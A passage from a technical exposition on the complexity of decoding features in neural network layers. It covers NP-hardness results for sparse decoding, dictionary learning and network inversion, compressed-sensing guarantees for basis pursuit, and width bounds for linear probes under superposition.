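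Approximating the smallest possible number of active features is also hard. Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that it is NP-hard to get within a factor of (1 − α) ln m of this minimum, for any α between 0 and 1. Here m is the total number of features, so for a million features ln m is about 14.

In the instances from Natarajan's reduction, the number of active features is a third of the number of neurons, or about 1,365 in a layer of 4,096 neurons. If the number of active features, k, stayed fixed as the layer grew, a decoder could try every possible support in polynomial time, although even ten active features out of a million would give too many supports to try in practice. The columns in these instances also overlap heavily, in a pattern that encodes the puzzle. For example, the directions for 123 and 234 have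 a cosine of 2/3, compared with 0 for perpendicular directions. When a dictionary has little overlap and few features are active, basis pursuit finds the sparsest explanation in polynomial time. Nobody has shown that a trained layer has a dictionary like the one in the reduction.

### The same problem with bits

Coding theorists proved a similar result much earlier. *On the inherent intractability of certain coding problems* (Berlekamp, McEliece and Van Tilborg, 1978) showed that decoding binary linear codes in general is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that proposed solutions can be checked quickly.

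A linear code protects a message with parity checks, each requiring a certain group of bits to contain an even number of ones. If noise flips some bits, some checks fail. The decoder receives the list of failed checks and looks for the smallest set of flipped bits that would explain it.

This is the sparsest-explanation problem in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Each bit has a column that marks the checks it belongs to, and the columns of the flipped bits add up to the pattern of failed checks. The six-element example also works unchanged. Berlekamp and colleagues used a close relative of exact cover, in which each triple takes one element from each of three groups.

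In lecture notes from a course at MIT, Sudan and Deshpande (2002), in *Algorithmic Introduction to Coding Theory*, listed three criticisms of such proofs:

- The code is part of the decoder's input, but an engineer can choose one code and spend years designing a decoder for it.
- The proofs allow more errors than the code is meant to correct.
- The codes in the proofs are very sparse tables of bits, unlike the codes that engineers use.

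Dumer, Micciancio and Sudan later proved that decoding remains NP-hard even when there are fewer errors than the code's minimum distance, the number of positions in which its two closest codewords differ. But the original codeword is guaranteed to be the nearest one only if the number of errors is less than half that distance. Sudan and Deshpande listed as an open question whether one algorithm could decode every code up to half the minimum distance.

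Hardness results for decoding binary codes are also difficult to apply to neural networks because the arithmetic differs. In a layer that fits the linear representation hypothesis, feature directions add by ordinary arithmetic, and a small change in one feature causes a small change in the activations. Binary codes add modulo 2, so a second contribution to a parity check cancels the first. A ReLU network can compute parities, but there is no evidence that trained layers store concepts in binary codes that are hard to decode.

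### Studying the code in advance

Interpretability researchers can prepare a decoder for one network in advance. Bruck and Naor (1990), in *The hardness of decoding linear codes with preprocessing*, proved that some codes remain hard to decode even if the decoder can spend unlimited time studying the code before receiving any words and keep notes of polynomial length.

The proof encodes the hard problem in the received word and keeps the code fixed. Sudan and Deshpande explain it with max cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The code has two bit positions for every pair of points. Each division of the points gives a codeword, with 11 for every pair it separates and 00 for every pair it keeps together. This code depends only on the number of points.

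The received word has 11 for each linked pair of points and 01 for each unlinked pair. An unlinked pair causes one error however the points are divided. A linked pair causes no errors if the division separates it and two if it doesn't. The nearest codeword therefore corresponds to the division that cuts the most links.

For example, let the points be A, B, C and D, with links AB, AC, BC and CD. Separating C from the rest cuts three links. Its codeword differs from the received word in one position for AD, one for BD and two for AB, or four in total. No division can do better, because none can cut all three links of the triangle ABC.

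Bruck and Naor need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because the notes could in principle contain information that no fast algorithm can compute. They assume that the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite series of problem classes built on top of NP, does not collapse to a finite number of levels. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The same trick works for sparse features. *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression* (2014) describes a dictionary that depends only on the number of elements in an exact-cover problem. It has four columns for every possible triple, whether or not the triple is on the list. One column selects the triple and the other three are helpers. If their values are s, t, u and v, the activation vector fixes s − t, s + u and v:

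| Triple | s − t | s + u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the list | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not on the list | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The sparse choices for a listed triple are to select it by setting s = t = 1 or leave it out by setting only u = 1, and each uses one helper. An unlisted triple can be left out by setting only v = 1, but selecting it would take all three helpers. A decoder limited to one helper per possible triple, plus one selection for every three elements, can therefore succeed only by finding an exact cover among the listed triples.

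Six elements have 20 possible triples, so the dictionary has 80 columns. It has 66 rows, one for each element and three for each triple. The budget is 20 + 2 = 22 active features, again a third of the number of neurons. A decoder built for this dictionary would still have to solve every exact-cover problem of the given size, because the activation vector determines which problem it gets. For a real layer to be hard to decode in this way, its inputs would have to activate features in combinations that encode such problems, and no one has found a trained layer where they do.

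Advance study can still make some decoding easier. The standard method for general binary codes, Prange's algorithm, picks as many positions as the message has bits, assumes that they contain no errors and solves for the message. It repeats this until a guess is right. For a 1,000-bit message, it needs about 1,000 guesses at an error rate of 0.69 per cent and about 10²¹ at 4.8 per cent. It takes polynomial time only up to an error rate of about (log n)/n, where n is the message length.

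Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues raised this limit for decoding with preprocessing to about (log n)²/n in *Decoding Balanced Linear Codes with Preprocessing* (2025). Their method applies to balanced codes, in which every codeword except the all-zero one has close to equal numbers of zeros and ones. The notes from preprocessing are a random sample of parity checks that each involve only a few bits. Finding these checks may take an enormous amount of computation, but it only has to be done once per code. The decoder then flips any bit if doing so reduces the number of failed checks.

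The improvement is small, since the tolerable error rate still falls towards zero as the message gets longer. Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that for most codes, no polynomial-length list of checks lets a decoder tolerate a much higher error rate if it decides only by counting failed checks, but they could not rule out better decoders of other kinds. Their result concerns bits and random-looking codes, so it doesn't give an error rate for neural activations. It does show that a decoder prepared for one code can work where the best known general-purpose decoder is too slow.

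### Finding the dictionary

Interpretability researchers usually have to find the feature directions first. Tillmann proved that one version of this task is also NP-hard. Given a table Y with one activation vector per column, the decoder must find a dictionary A of feature directions and a table F of feature values such that AF = Y exactly and F has as few non-zero entries as possible. The number of features is fixed in advance and smaller than the number of activation vectors, because otherwise the decoder could use every activation vector as its own feature direction.

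For example, suppose two neurons produce the activation vectors (1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) on four inputs. If each neuron is its own feature, the table of feature values has seven non-zero entries. If the feature directions are (1, 1) and (1, 0) instead, it has four, because each activation vector equals one of the feature directions.

Tillmann's theorem holds even when there are as many features as neurons, as in this example. The dictionary A is then an invertible square matrix, and the feature values are F = A⁻¹Y. The task is to choose A⁻¹ so that F has as many zeros as possible. This problem, called matrix sparsification, is NP-hard by a reduction from a version of max cut.

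The worst-case hardness of finding a dictionary therefore comes from the search for the directions, not from superposition. Two features on two neurons need not overlap, and once someone has found a square dictionary, reading the features takes one matrix multiplication.

It also takes more than polynomial time to find a solution whose number of non-zero entries is within a factor of 2^((log d)^(1−ε)) of the minimum, for any fixed ε > 0. This factor grows faster than any power of log d. The proof assumes that some problems in NP have no quasi-polynomial algorithm, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that Aaronson reported doesn't settle whether this assumption is true, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be much slower than quasi-polynomial.

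Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2015), in *Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation*, gave a second proof that dictionary learning is NP-hard, by reduction from the densest cut problem. They also built a practical algorithm that always converges to a stationary point, a solution that no small adjustment improves to first order. The algorithm removed noise from images about as well and as fast as K-SVD, a standard method, but it is not guaranteed to find the sparsest dictionary.

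The hard tables in Tillmann's proof consist of zeros and ones that encode a max-cut problem. Activations from a trained network come from ordinary text or images, and nobody has shown that they contain such a pattern. For data in which features switch on at random, some algorithms provably find the dictionary under certain conditions.

The theorem's task also differs from the one interpretability researchers work on. A sparse autoencoder allows some reconstruction error, and its training usually penalises the sum of the feature values instead of the number of non-zero ones. Tillmann left the hardness of both variants open. Even the sparsest description of a sample may use directions that the network doesn't use, so a decoder could fail to find that description and still find the network's features.

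### Recovering the input

In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) studied how to recover the short list of numbers from which an image generator produced a picture, given the picture. Mathematically, this is the same as recovering a network's input from its activations. The decoder receives the network's weights and an activation vector, and must decide whether any input produces that vector.

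Finding an input that produces a given output is easy for a single ReLU layer. A positive output equals the neuron's weighted sum of inputs, and an output of 0 means that the sum was at most 0. These equations and inequalities form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

Two layers are enough to make the task NP-hard when every input is either 1 or −1. The proof starts from 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The network has one neuron per condition. For this one, the neuron computes

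ReLU(−A − B + C − 2)

with 1 for true and −1 for false. If A and B are false and C is true, the condition fails and the result is ReLU(1 + 1 + 1 − 2) = 1. In every other case the result is 0. The second layer adds up these neurons, so its output is 0 exactly when the input satisfies all the conditions. Anyone who can find an input that produces 0 has solved the 3SAT problem.

If the inputs can be any real numbers, Lei and colleagues use four layers. The first two limit every input to the range from −1 to 1. A second output sums the absolute values of the limited inputs, and requiring this sum to equal the number of inputs forces each limited value to be exactly 1 or −1.

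The final layer in these proofs has one or two neurons, however large the input is, and keeps almost no information about it. Many inputs may satisfy the same conditions, and then the activations don't determine which one the network received. The concept "all conditions hold" is easy to read from the output, because it holds exactly when the output is 0. Finding an input that satisfies the conditions is hard, but that is a different task from recovering the information the layer has kept. A trained network may also discard a lot of information, but that alone doesn't give its layers the structure of a hard 3SAT problem.

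An approximate answer, such as a slightly blurred photograph, would often be good enough. In *MixCon*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved that approximate recovery is hard too, unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. They start from 3SAT problems in which each variable appears in at most B conditions. Even if all the conditions can hold together, it is hard to satisfy much more than 7/8 of them, which is the average share satisfied by random guessing. The network's output layer contains 100B² copies of the absolute value of each input, with a target of 1, so any input far from 1 or −1 causes a large error. Rounding a good approximate answer then gives true or false values that satisfy much more than 7/8 of the conditions, so finding such an answer must also be hard.

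The theorem shows that some constant level of error is hard to reach, but the constant is tiny. The proof takes B to be at least 10 million, which means at least 10¹⁶ copies of every input. It shows the hardness of reaching a typical error of 1/(60B) per output neuron, which is less than two billionths. The proof is compatible with a decoder whose error is one millionth, which would be more than accurate enough for interpretability.

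Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary trained layers are much easier to invert. They trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, and tried to reconstruct its input images by gradient descent from the activations after its second block of layers. They repeated the experiment with a training penalty that pulled the activation vectors of different classes closer together. The table gives the network's accuracy and the average similarity between the original and reconstructed images, where 1 means identical.

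| Images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Similarity, ordinary | Similarity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 98.6% | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Clothing | 89.8% | 88.9% | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| House numbers | 88.4% | 88.2% | 0.76 | 0.61 |

The reconstructions from the ordinary networks were recognisable. The penalty made the reconstructions worse and reduced accuracy only slightly, so training can make a layer harder to invert while keeping it useful for its task. But these figures measure how well particular attacks worked, and a better attack might still succeed against the penalised networks.

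Other researchers tried to show that inversion takes exponential time. In *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, Duman Keles and Hegde (2023) derived a lower bound of about 2ⁿ steps for exact inversion with n inputs, and similar bounds for several kinds of approximate inversion. Li and colleagues also derived a nearly exponential bound. All of these bounds depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it. Aaronson reported in 2026 that the original hypothesis had been refuted, which also refutes the stronger version, so the bounds no longer have a basis. The reductions behind them are still correct and still prove NP-hardness.

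### Networks that are easy to invert

Lei and colleagues also found a class of networks for which exact recovery takes polynomial time. In these networks, the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, and each layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before. On any input, about half of a layer's neurons are positive, and each positive neuron gives an exact linear equation for the previous layer's values. For example, a layer of 100 neurons that follows one of 20 gives about 50 equations for 20 unknowns. The decoder solves these equations one layer at a time, working back from the output to the input. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the input gets longer.

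This works because each step has only one solution. If a step had several, the decoder might have to carry a complicated set of possible answers backwards through the network. In an example from Lei and colleagues, a two-layer network outputs 1 for the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, 3), but 2 for the point halfway between them. A linear program can't describe the set of inputs that give 1, because a linear program's solutions always include every point between any two solutions.

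The difficulty of decoding also depends on the activation function. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero, so it loses no information. If the weight matrices lose no information either, the decoder can undo each layer exactly, even if the weights aren't random.

In tests on random two-layer networks with 250 hidden neurons and 600 outputs, the layer-by-layer method recovered the input every time when it had up to 109 numbers. Gradient descent failed completely when the input had 60 or more. On a small trained generator of handwritten digits, with layers of 20, 60 and 784 neurons, the layer-by-layer method recovered the input accurately in most cases, even with some noise, while gradient descent usually got stuck. Networks with trained weights are therefore not necessarily hard to invert, although this one was tiny and each layer was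 wider than the last. Classifiers generally become narrower towards the output, so their later layers may provide too few equations to determine the input.

The guarantees are weaker with noise because the error bound can grow by a constant factor at every layer. *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* (2020) points out that the analysis also needs each layer to have more non-zero activations than the previous layer has neurons. The paper extends the approach to networks whose weights aren't random by treating inversion as a sequence of sparse-recovery problems, one for each layer. Such a decoder can use the fact that few neurons in a hidden layer are active, even if the next layer alone doesn't provide enough equations to determine the activations.

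## The argument that sparse features are quick to read

The argument for quick decoding starts from the fact that each neuron in an ordinary layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and then applies a simple function such as ReLU. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if a feature has its own direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step, using weights that match the direction. A network that stored the feature in a more complicated form would need several layers to recover it. Training may therefore favor features that one weighted sum can read, and researchers can compute the same sum.

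Interference causes only small errors as long as few features are active and their directions are nearly at right angles. For example, if 20 features with values of at most 1 are active and each overlaps with a probe's weights by at most 0.01, the reading is off by at most 0.2. The computation is also fast, since reading a million features from 4,096 neurons takes about four billion multiplications, which a graphics chip can do in well under a second.

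The hardness proofs are consistent with this argument because they concern layers that don't meet its assumptions. In the layer that hides whether a text is in French, the concept of French has no feature direction. In the layers built from exact cover, many features are active and their directions overlap heavily.

The remaining question is how many neurons a layer needs for the argument to hold. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the early 2000s as compressed sensing, which means recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as arguably just "taking these ideas seriously in the context of neural representations".

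### When there is only one sparse explanation

A decoder can only recover the features if a single sparse list of feature values explains the activations. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, gave a condition on the dictionary that guarantees this. Write ‖v‖² for the sum of the squares of the numbers in a list v. For each s, the restricted isometry constant δₛ is the smallest number such that

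(1 − δₛ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Af‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖f‖²

for every list f with at most s non-zero values. If all feature directions had length 1 and were at right angles to each other, δₛ would be 0. With more features than neurons that is impossible, but δₛ can still be small. The dictionary then behaves almost like a set of perpendicular directions, provided that only s of them are in use at a time.

If δ₂ₖ is less than 1, no activation vector has two different k-sparse explanations. Suppose f and g were two such explanations of the same h. Their difference would have at most 2k non-zero values, and A(f − g) would be zero. The left-hand inequality would then imply that ‖f − g‖² is also zero, so f and g would be the same list.

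This doesn't provide a fast way to find the explanation, because there are still far too many supports to try.

### Why basis pursuit finds it

Basis pursuit takes only polynomial time because its search for the smallest sum of absolute values is a linear program. With an extra variable tᵢ for the absolute value of each feature, the program is:

minimise t₁ + … + tₘ, subject to Af = h and −tᵢ ≤ fᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i

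Candes and Tao proved that the answer is exactly the true list of feature values if the restricted isometry constants are small enough. Their original condition involved up to 3k features at a time. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a later version that only requires δ₂ₖ to be less than √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

The proof works by showing that a certain list of weights w exists. Its weighted sum w·aᵢ must be 1 for every active feature with a positive value, −1 for every active feature with a negative value, and strictly between −1 and 1 for every inactive feature. If g is any list that explains h, then

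|g₁| + … + |gₘ| ≥ g₁(w·a₁) + … + gₘ(w·aₘ) = w·h

because no w·aᵢ is larger than 1 in absolute value. For the true list f, the two sides are equal. No other explanation can therefore have a smaller sum, and an explanation that uses any inactive feature has a strictly larger one.

For example, suppose two neurons store three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). This vector could come from features 1 and 2 with the values 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, or from feature 3 with the value 1. Basis pursuit returns the second explanation, and w = (0.6, 0.8) proves that this is correct, since the three weighted sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A probe that used feature 2's direction would read 0.8, although feature 2 is inactive.

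The method fails on the same dictionary if two features can be active at once. The activation vector (1, 1) could come from features 1 and 2, each with the value 1. It could also come from feature 1 with the value 0.25 and feature 3 with the value 1.25, which gives a smaller sum. Both explanations use two active features, so no decoder could determine which is correct without further information.

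If each active direction were exactly perpendicular to every other direction, w could be the sum of the active directions, with a minus sign for each negative feature. When the directions overlap slightly, Candes and Tao adjust this sum until the weighted sums for the active features are exactly 1 or −1. The restricted isometry condition ensures that the adjustment is small and that only a few inactive features could still have large weighted sums. Further corrections then reduce those sums. The decoder doesn't need to compute w to solve the linear program.

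### How many neurons basis pursuit needs

If the dictionary's entries are drawn at random from a bell curve, it almost certainly allows basis pursuit to recover every k-sparse list once the number of neurons reaches

d = O(k log(m/k))

The O notation hides a constant factor. For a fixed k, the number of neurons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, m, so the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons. But Elhage and colleagues noted that if each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, k grows in proportion to m, and so must the number of neurons.

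Any algorithm that recovers the features despite small errors in the activations needs on the order of k log(m/k) neurons, even with unlimited computing time. Basis pursuit needs at most a constant multiple of this number, so a slower algorithm with the same error tolerance could reduce the width by at most a constant factor. This makes compressed sensing strong evidence against computational hardness for layers that satisfy its conditions.

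It is difficult to check whether a trained layer satisfies them. For a million features and k = 50, the definition of δ₂ₖ covers every set of 100 features, and there are about 10⁴⁴² such sets. Rudelson and Vershynin noted in *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* that all the constructions they knew of were random for this reason. A trained dictionary is not random, but it may still have the property.

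Decoding can still work when the condition isn't met. When there were half as many neurons as features, Candes and Tao could prove success only if at most 0.023 per cent of features were active. In their experiments, basis pursuit worked with up to about 17 per cent of features active.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

A researcher can run basis pursuit quickly on a computer, but a network can't solve a linear program in one layer. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish two claims that interpretability researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that h = Af. Linear accessibility means that each feature i also has a linear probe bᵢ that always recovers its value to within ε.

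A feature's probe need not point in the same direction as the feature. For example, if "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), the two directions overlap heavily. The probes (1, −4/3) for "cat" and (0, 5/3) for "happy" still read both features without error, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

Garg and colleagues also construct dictionaries in which all the feature directions are almost parallel and every feature is still easy to read. They start with nearly perpendicular directions, then add one long vector to every feature direction and a second long vector to every probe. These two vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the original directions and probes, so the readings hardly change. This only works with long vectors, because if all probes and feature directions have lengths close to 1, each probe must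 nearly match its own feature's direction, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular. In general, reading a feature easily depends on its probe having little overlap with the directions of other features.

Reading features with a small error is a stricter requirement than telling "active" from "inactive" with a threshold. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* why a network may need to meet it. If a threshold separates active from inactive by only a tiny margin for each of two features, a further layer may be unable to compute whether both are active. Two neurons are enough to make this combination readable if the readings have a small error.

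### Why a width of order k² log m is enough

Garg and colleagues prove that, for any fixed ε, O(k² log m) neurons in a layer are enough for linear probes to read all m features to within ε on every k-sparse input with feature values between −1 and 1.

The proof uses random directions. Set every entry of every feature direction to 1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, and use each direction as its own probe. Every direction then has length 1, so each probe reads its own feature at full strength. The overlap between two different directions is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to 0. The probability that it exceeds a limit μ is at most

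2 exp(−dμ²/2)

There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of directions, so the probability that any pair's overlap exceeds the limit is less than m² exp(−dμ²/2). With d = 4 ln(m)/μ² neurons, this bound equals 1. The probability is therefore below 1, so at least one set of coin tosses keeps every overlap within the limit.

The last step is to choose μ = ε/k. At most k active features interfere with any reading, and each contributes at most ε/k, so the total interference is at most ε. The number of neurons is then

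d = 4k² ln(m)/ε²

The factor k² appears because the proof allows for the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. On a typical input much of it cancels, and Vompa shows that a width proportional to k log m is then enough.

### Why a linear decoder needs almost that many

The random construction might just be wasteful, so Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Any dictionary and any set of linear probes that meet the same standard need at least on the order of

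(k²/log k) × log(m/k)

neurons. The proof looks at a table with one row per probe and one column per feature. The entry in row i and column j is the reading of probe i when only feature j is active, with the value 1. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the others are interference.

All the readings come from the same d activations, so the table has rank at most d, meaning that at most d of its rows are linearly independent. Noga Alon proved that a large table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entries must be larger than ε/k.

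The proof makes a probe fail by adding up interference from several of the up to k active features, since a single large entry isn't enough. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features, or about 4,975 when there are a million features and k = 50. If d is too small, each group contains at least one pair in which one feature's probe picks up more than ε/k from the other feature.

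These pairs form a network, with a point for every feature and a link between the two features in each pair. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of links needed for every group of this size to contain at least one. Here that number is at least 2 × k × m, or 100 million. That averages 100 links for each of the million probes, so at least one probe picks up too much interference from 100 or more other features.

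At least 50 of these features shift the reading in the same direction. An input that activates only 50 of them, each with the value 1, shifts the reading by more than 50 × ε/50 = ε. The probe's own feature is inactive on this input, so the reading should be within ε of 0. The decoder therefore fails, which proves that d was too small.

### Adding a bias and an activation function

A neuron does slightly more than a linear probe, because it adds a constant, called a bias, and then applies an activation function. Garg and colleagues prove that this hardly reduces the number of neurons needed. Suppose that ReLU(w·h + b) is positive exactly when a yes-or-no feature is active. ReLU is positive exactly when its input is, so the feature is active exactly when w·h is greater than −b, which a linear probe with a threshold can check. The argument also works for any activation function that always increases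 with its input.

The lower bound also applies to readings with a threshold. We can scale each probe to read 1 when only its own feature is active, so its threshold must be below 1 to detect that feature. If the layer is too narrow, then by the same argument as before, some probe has k other features that each add more than 1/k to its reading, or k that each subtract more than 1/k. In the first case, activating only those k features pushes the reading above the threshold even though the probe's own feature is inactive. A similar argument covers the second case, where interference can hide an active feature.

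In the one-neuron example from the first section, ReLU raised R², a measure of average accuracy, from 0.5 to about 0.947. ReLU can remove small or negative readings, but it can't help when interference makes an inactive feature look exactly like an active one. The standard encoder of a sparse autoencoder also consists of weighted sums, a bias and an activation function, so Vompa counts it as a linear decoder.

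The bound may not apply to decoders with more steps. Garg and colleagues leave open what a two-layer network could do, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can do sparse decoding step by step over several layers. A network could therefore use features that it packs too densely for a single layer to read. Researchers who knew the dictionary could decode such a layer in polynomial time with basis pursuit if the layer met the conditions of compressed sensing.

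### The two scalings in numbers

The table gives the widths for a million features of which at most 50 are active, using natural logarithms. The rows marked "scaling only" leave out the constants.

| Decoder | Formula | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, scaling only | k ln(m/k) | about 500 |
| Basis pursuit, proven to suffice | 11.7k(1.5 + ln(m/k)) | about 6,700 |
| Linear, scaling only | k² ln m | about 35,000 |
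| Linear, proven to suffice for ε = 0.5 | 4k² ln(m)/ε² | about 550,000 |
| Linear, lower bound, scaling only | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | about 6,300 |

The scalings alone suggest that a linear decoder needs about 70 times as many neurons, but the constants change both figures a lot. Rudelson and Vershynin proved the constant of 11.7 for random dictionaries and all k-sparse inputs, ignoring a correction that vanishes for large problems. Earlier proofs had constants of 2,000 or more, which would put the width at around a million neurons. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (2011) quotes a bound of only 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4 neurons, or about 1,050, for a single given input.

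The tolerance matters even more for the linear decoder. The sufficient width grows with 1/ε², so at ε = 0.1 it is nearly 14 million neurons. A layer with one neuron per feature needs only a million and has no interference, so the random construction is useless at this tolerance. With these numbers, it saves neurons only if ε is above about 0.37.

The lower bound has an unknown constant, so it doesn't prove that a linear decoder needs more than 6,700 neurons here. It also formally requires ε to be above 0.79 for these values of m and k, but it carries over to smaller ε with a weaker constant, because a width too small for a loose tolerance is also too small for a strict one. The theorems do show that doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width needed for basis pursuit and roughly quadruples it for a linear decoder.

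In a layer of 4,096 neurons that stores a million features in random directions, basis pursuit is proven to work with up to about 29 active features, while a linear decoder is proven to keep its errors below 0.5 with only up to 4. These guarantees hold for the worst possible combination of features, and both decoders can do better on most inputs.

Both decoders run in polynomial time in the number of neurons and features. If a layer is wide enough for basis pursuit but too narrow for linear decoding, the next layer can't read every feature in one step. Even in that case, the features are not hard to decode in the sense of complexity theory.

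### Activations that no decoder can separate

Below a certain width, or with an unsuitable dictionary, an activation vector doesn't contain enough information to identify its features. Candes and Tao describe the general case, in which a few feature directions, each multiplied by a nonzero number, add up to zero. Moving some terms to the other side of the equation gives two different sets of features that produce the same activation vector.

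The first section's three directions, spaced 120 degrees apart, are the simplest case of this in which no two directions lie on the same line, since a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. They show how the result depends on both the decoder and the number of active features. In the table, each active feature has the value 1 and the decoders allow only non-negative values. The last column gives the non-negative explanation with the smallest sum, which is what basis pursuit returns under this constraint.

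| Active features | Overlap of h with each direction | After ReLU | Basis pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The two decoders differ only when two features are active, in which case ReLU halves the values and basis pursuit returns them exactly. No decoder can distinguish the last two rows, even with unlimited time. If features could be negative, the second row would be ambiguous too, because a₁ + a₂ = −a₃, so the activations could also come from feature 3 with the value −1.

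Three directions in a plane can't be spread out more evenly than this, so keeping directions far apart doesn't always prevent such collisions. Small overlaps do prevent them when few features are active, but Shi and colleagues explain that this test excludes many cases where basis pursuit works. In a layer of 4,096 neurons with far more features than neurons, some pair of unit-length directions must have an overlap of at least about 1/64. An argument that only adds up the largest possible overlaps can therefore guarantee a linear reading to within 0.5 for at most about 32 active features. The restricted isometry condition can cover more active features because it depends on how whole groups of directions combine.

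### Storing features is cheaper than computing them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, and this takes many more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that compute many ANDs at once, where each AND is active exactly when two given input features are both active. Computing m such features takes at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons, while O(log m) neurons can be enough to store them.

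The lower bound comes from counting. With a million input features there are about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, so it takes about 39 bits to specify one AND and 39 million bits to specify a million of them. The network's weights must contain this information, because computing a different list of ANDs requires different weights. If one square matrix of 16-bit weights holds all of it, the layer needs at least 1,560 neurons. The bound scales the same way if the network may get a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half. Adler and Shavit also built networks that need only O(√m log m) neurons if the number of active features stays fixed.

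The bound applies to networks that must be able to compute any list of ANDs, and a single fixed task can require a smaller network. Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that has far fewer neurons than there are pairs of features, yet linear probes can read the AND of every pair from it.

This limit also affects how long decoding takes. A layer could in principle store exponentially many features for a fixed k, and writing down all their values would then take time exponential in the number of neurons. But for the tasks that Adler and Shavit studied, a network with n neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. A decoder that is given the feature directions can read that many features in polynomial time.

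## Average-case against worst-case hardness

NP-hardness proofs and the guarantees for linear decoders both concern the worst case, which ordinary text and images may never produce. Decoders' average performance therefore also matters. Theorists can average over random draws of the inputs, the dictionary or, in principle, the trained network.

A high average success rate over one distribution doesn't guarantee a high rate over another. Suppose a decoder succeeds in 99 per cent of cases when both the dictionary and the input are random. It might fail on 1 per cent of the inputs for every dictionary, which a researcher could tolerate, or on every input for 1 per cent of the dictionaries. In the second case, a researcher whose network had one of those dictionaries couldn't decode any of its activations.

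### Random inputs to a fixed dictionary

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) compares random and worst-case inputs for the same simple decoder. Every feature is either 0 or 1. The decoder computes the overlap of the activation vector with each feature direction, adds a bias for that feature and applies ReLU. It succeeds if the result is positive for the active features and zero for all others.

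A dictionary of 50 features in 25 neurons illustrates the worst case. All its feature directions have length 1, and any two have an overlap of either 1/7 or −1/7. When any three features are active, an inactive feature reads at most 3/7 and an active one at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold of 1/2 separates them. When four are active, the same feature can read 4/7 if it is inactive and 1 − 3/7 = 4/7 if it is active, so no threshold works for every set of four.

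The worst-case limit depends on each feature's most positive and most negative overlaps with the other features. The k largest positive overlaps can make a feature look active when it isn't, and the k − 1 most negative ones can make it look inactive when it is active. The decoder can recover every set of up to k active features exactly when, for each feature, the sizes of these overlaps add up to less than the squared length of its direction. If all overlaps have the same size and there are many more features than neurons, that size is about 1/√d and the limit is about √d/2 active features.

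Random inputs allow many more. Suppose each feature is active independently with the same probability. The overlaps of the active features then have mixed signs and partly cancel, so k of them typically add up to about √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that the decoder finds the whole support with probability at least 1 − δ if the average number of active features is at most

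d × (1/(8 ln(2m/δ)) − μ/6)

where μ is the size of the largest overlap. The formula assumes directions of length 1 that are spread evenly over the space. If μ is small enough, the limit is of order d/log m.

The table applies both results to a million features and a failure probability of 1 per cent. It assumes that dictionaries with equal-sized overlaps exist for these widths.

| Neurons | Active features, random supports | Active features, every support |
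|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16 | 32 |
| 10,400 | 51 | 51 |
| 65,536 | 387 | 132 |

The first row looks odd, because a decoder that can read every set of 32 features can also read a random one. The limit for every support is exact, but the limit for random supports is only what the proof guarantees, so the formulas show the advantage of averaging only above about 10,400 neurons.

### A fixed input and a random dictionary

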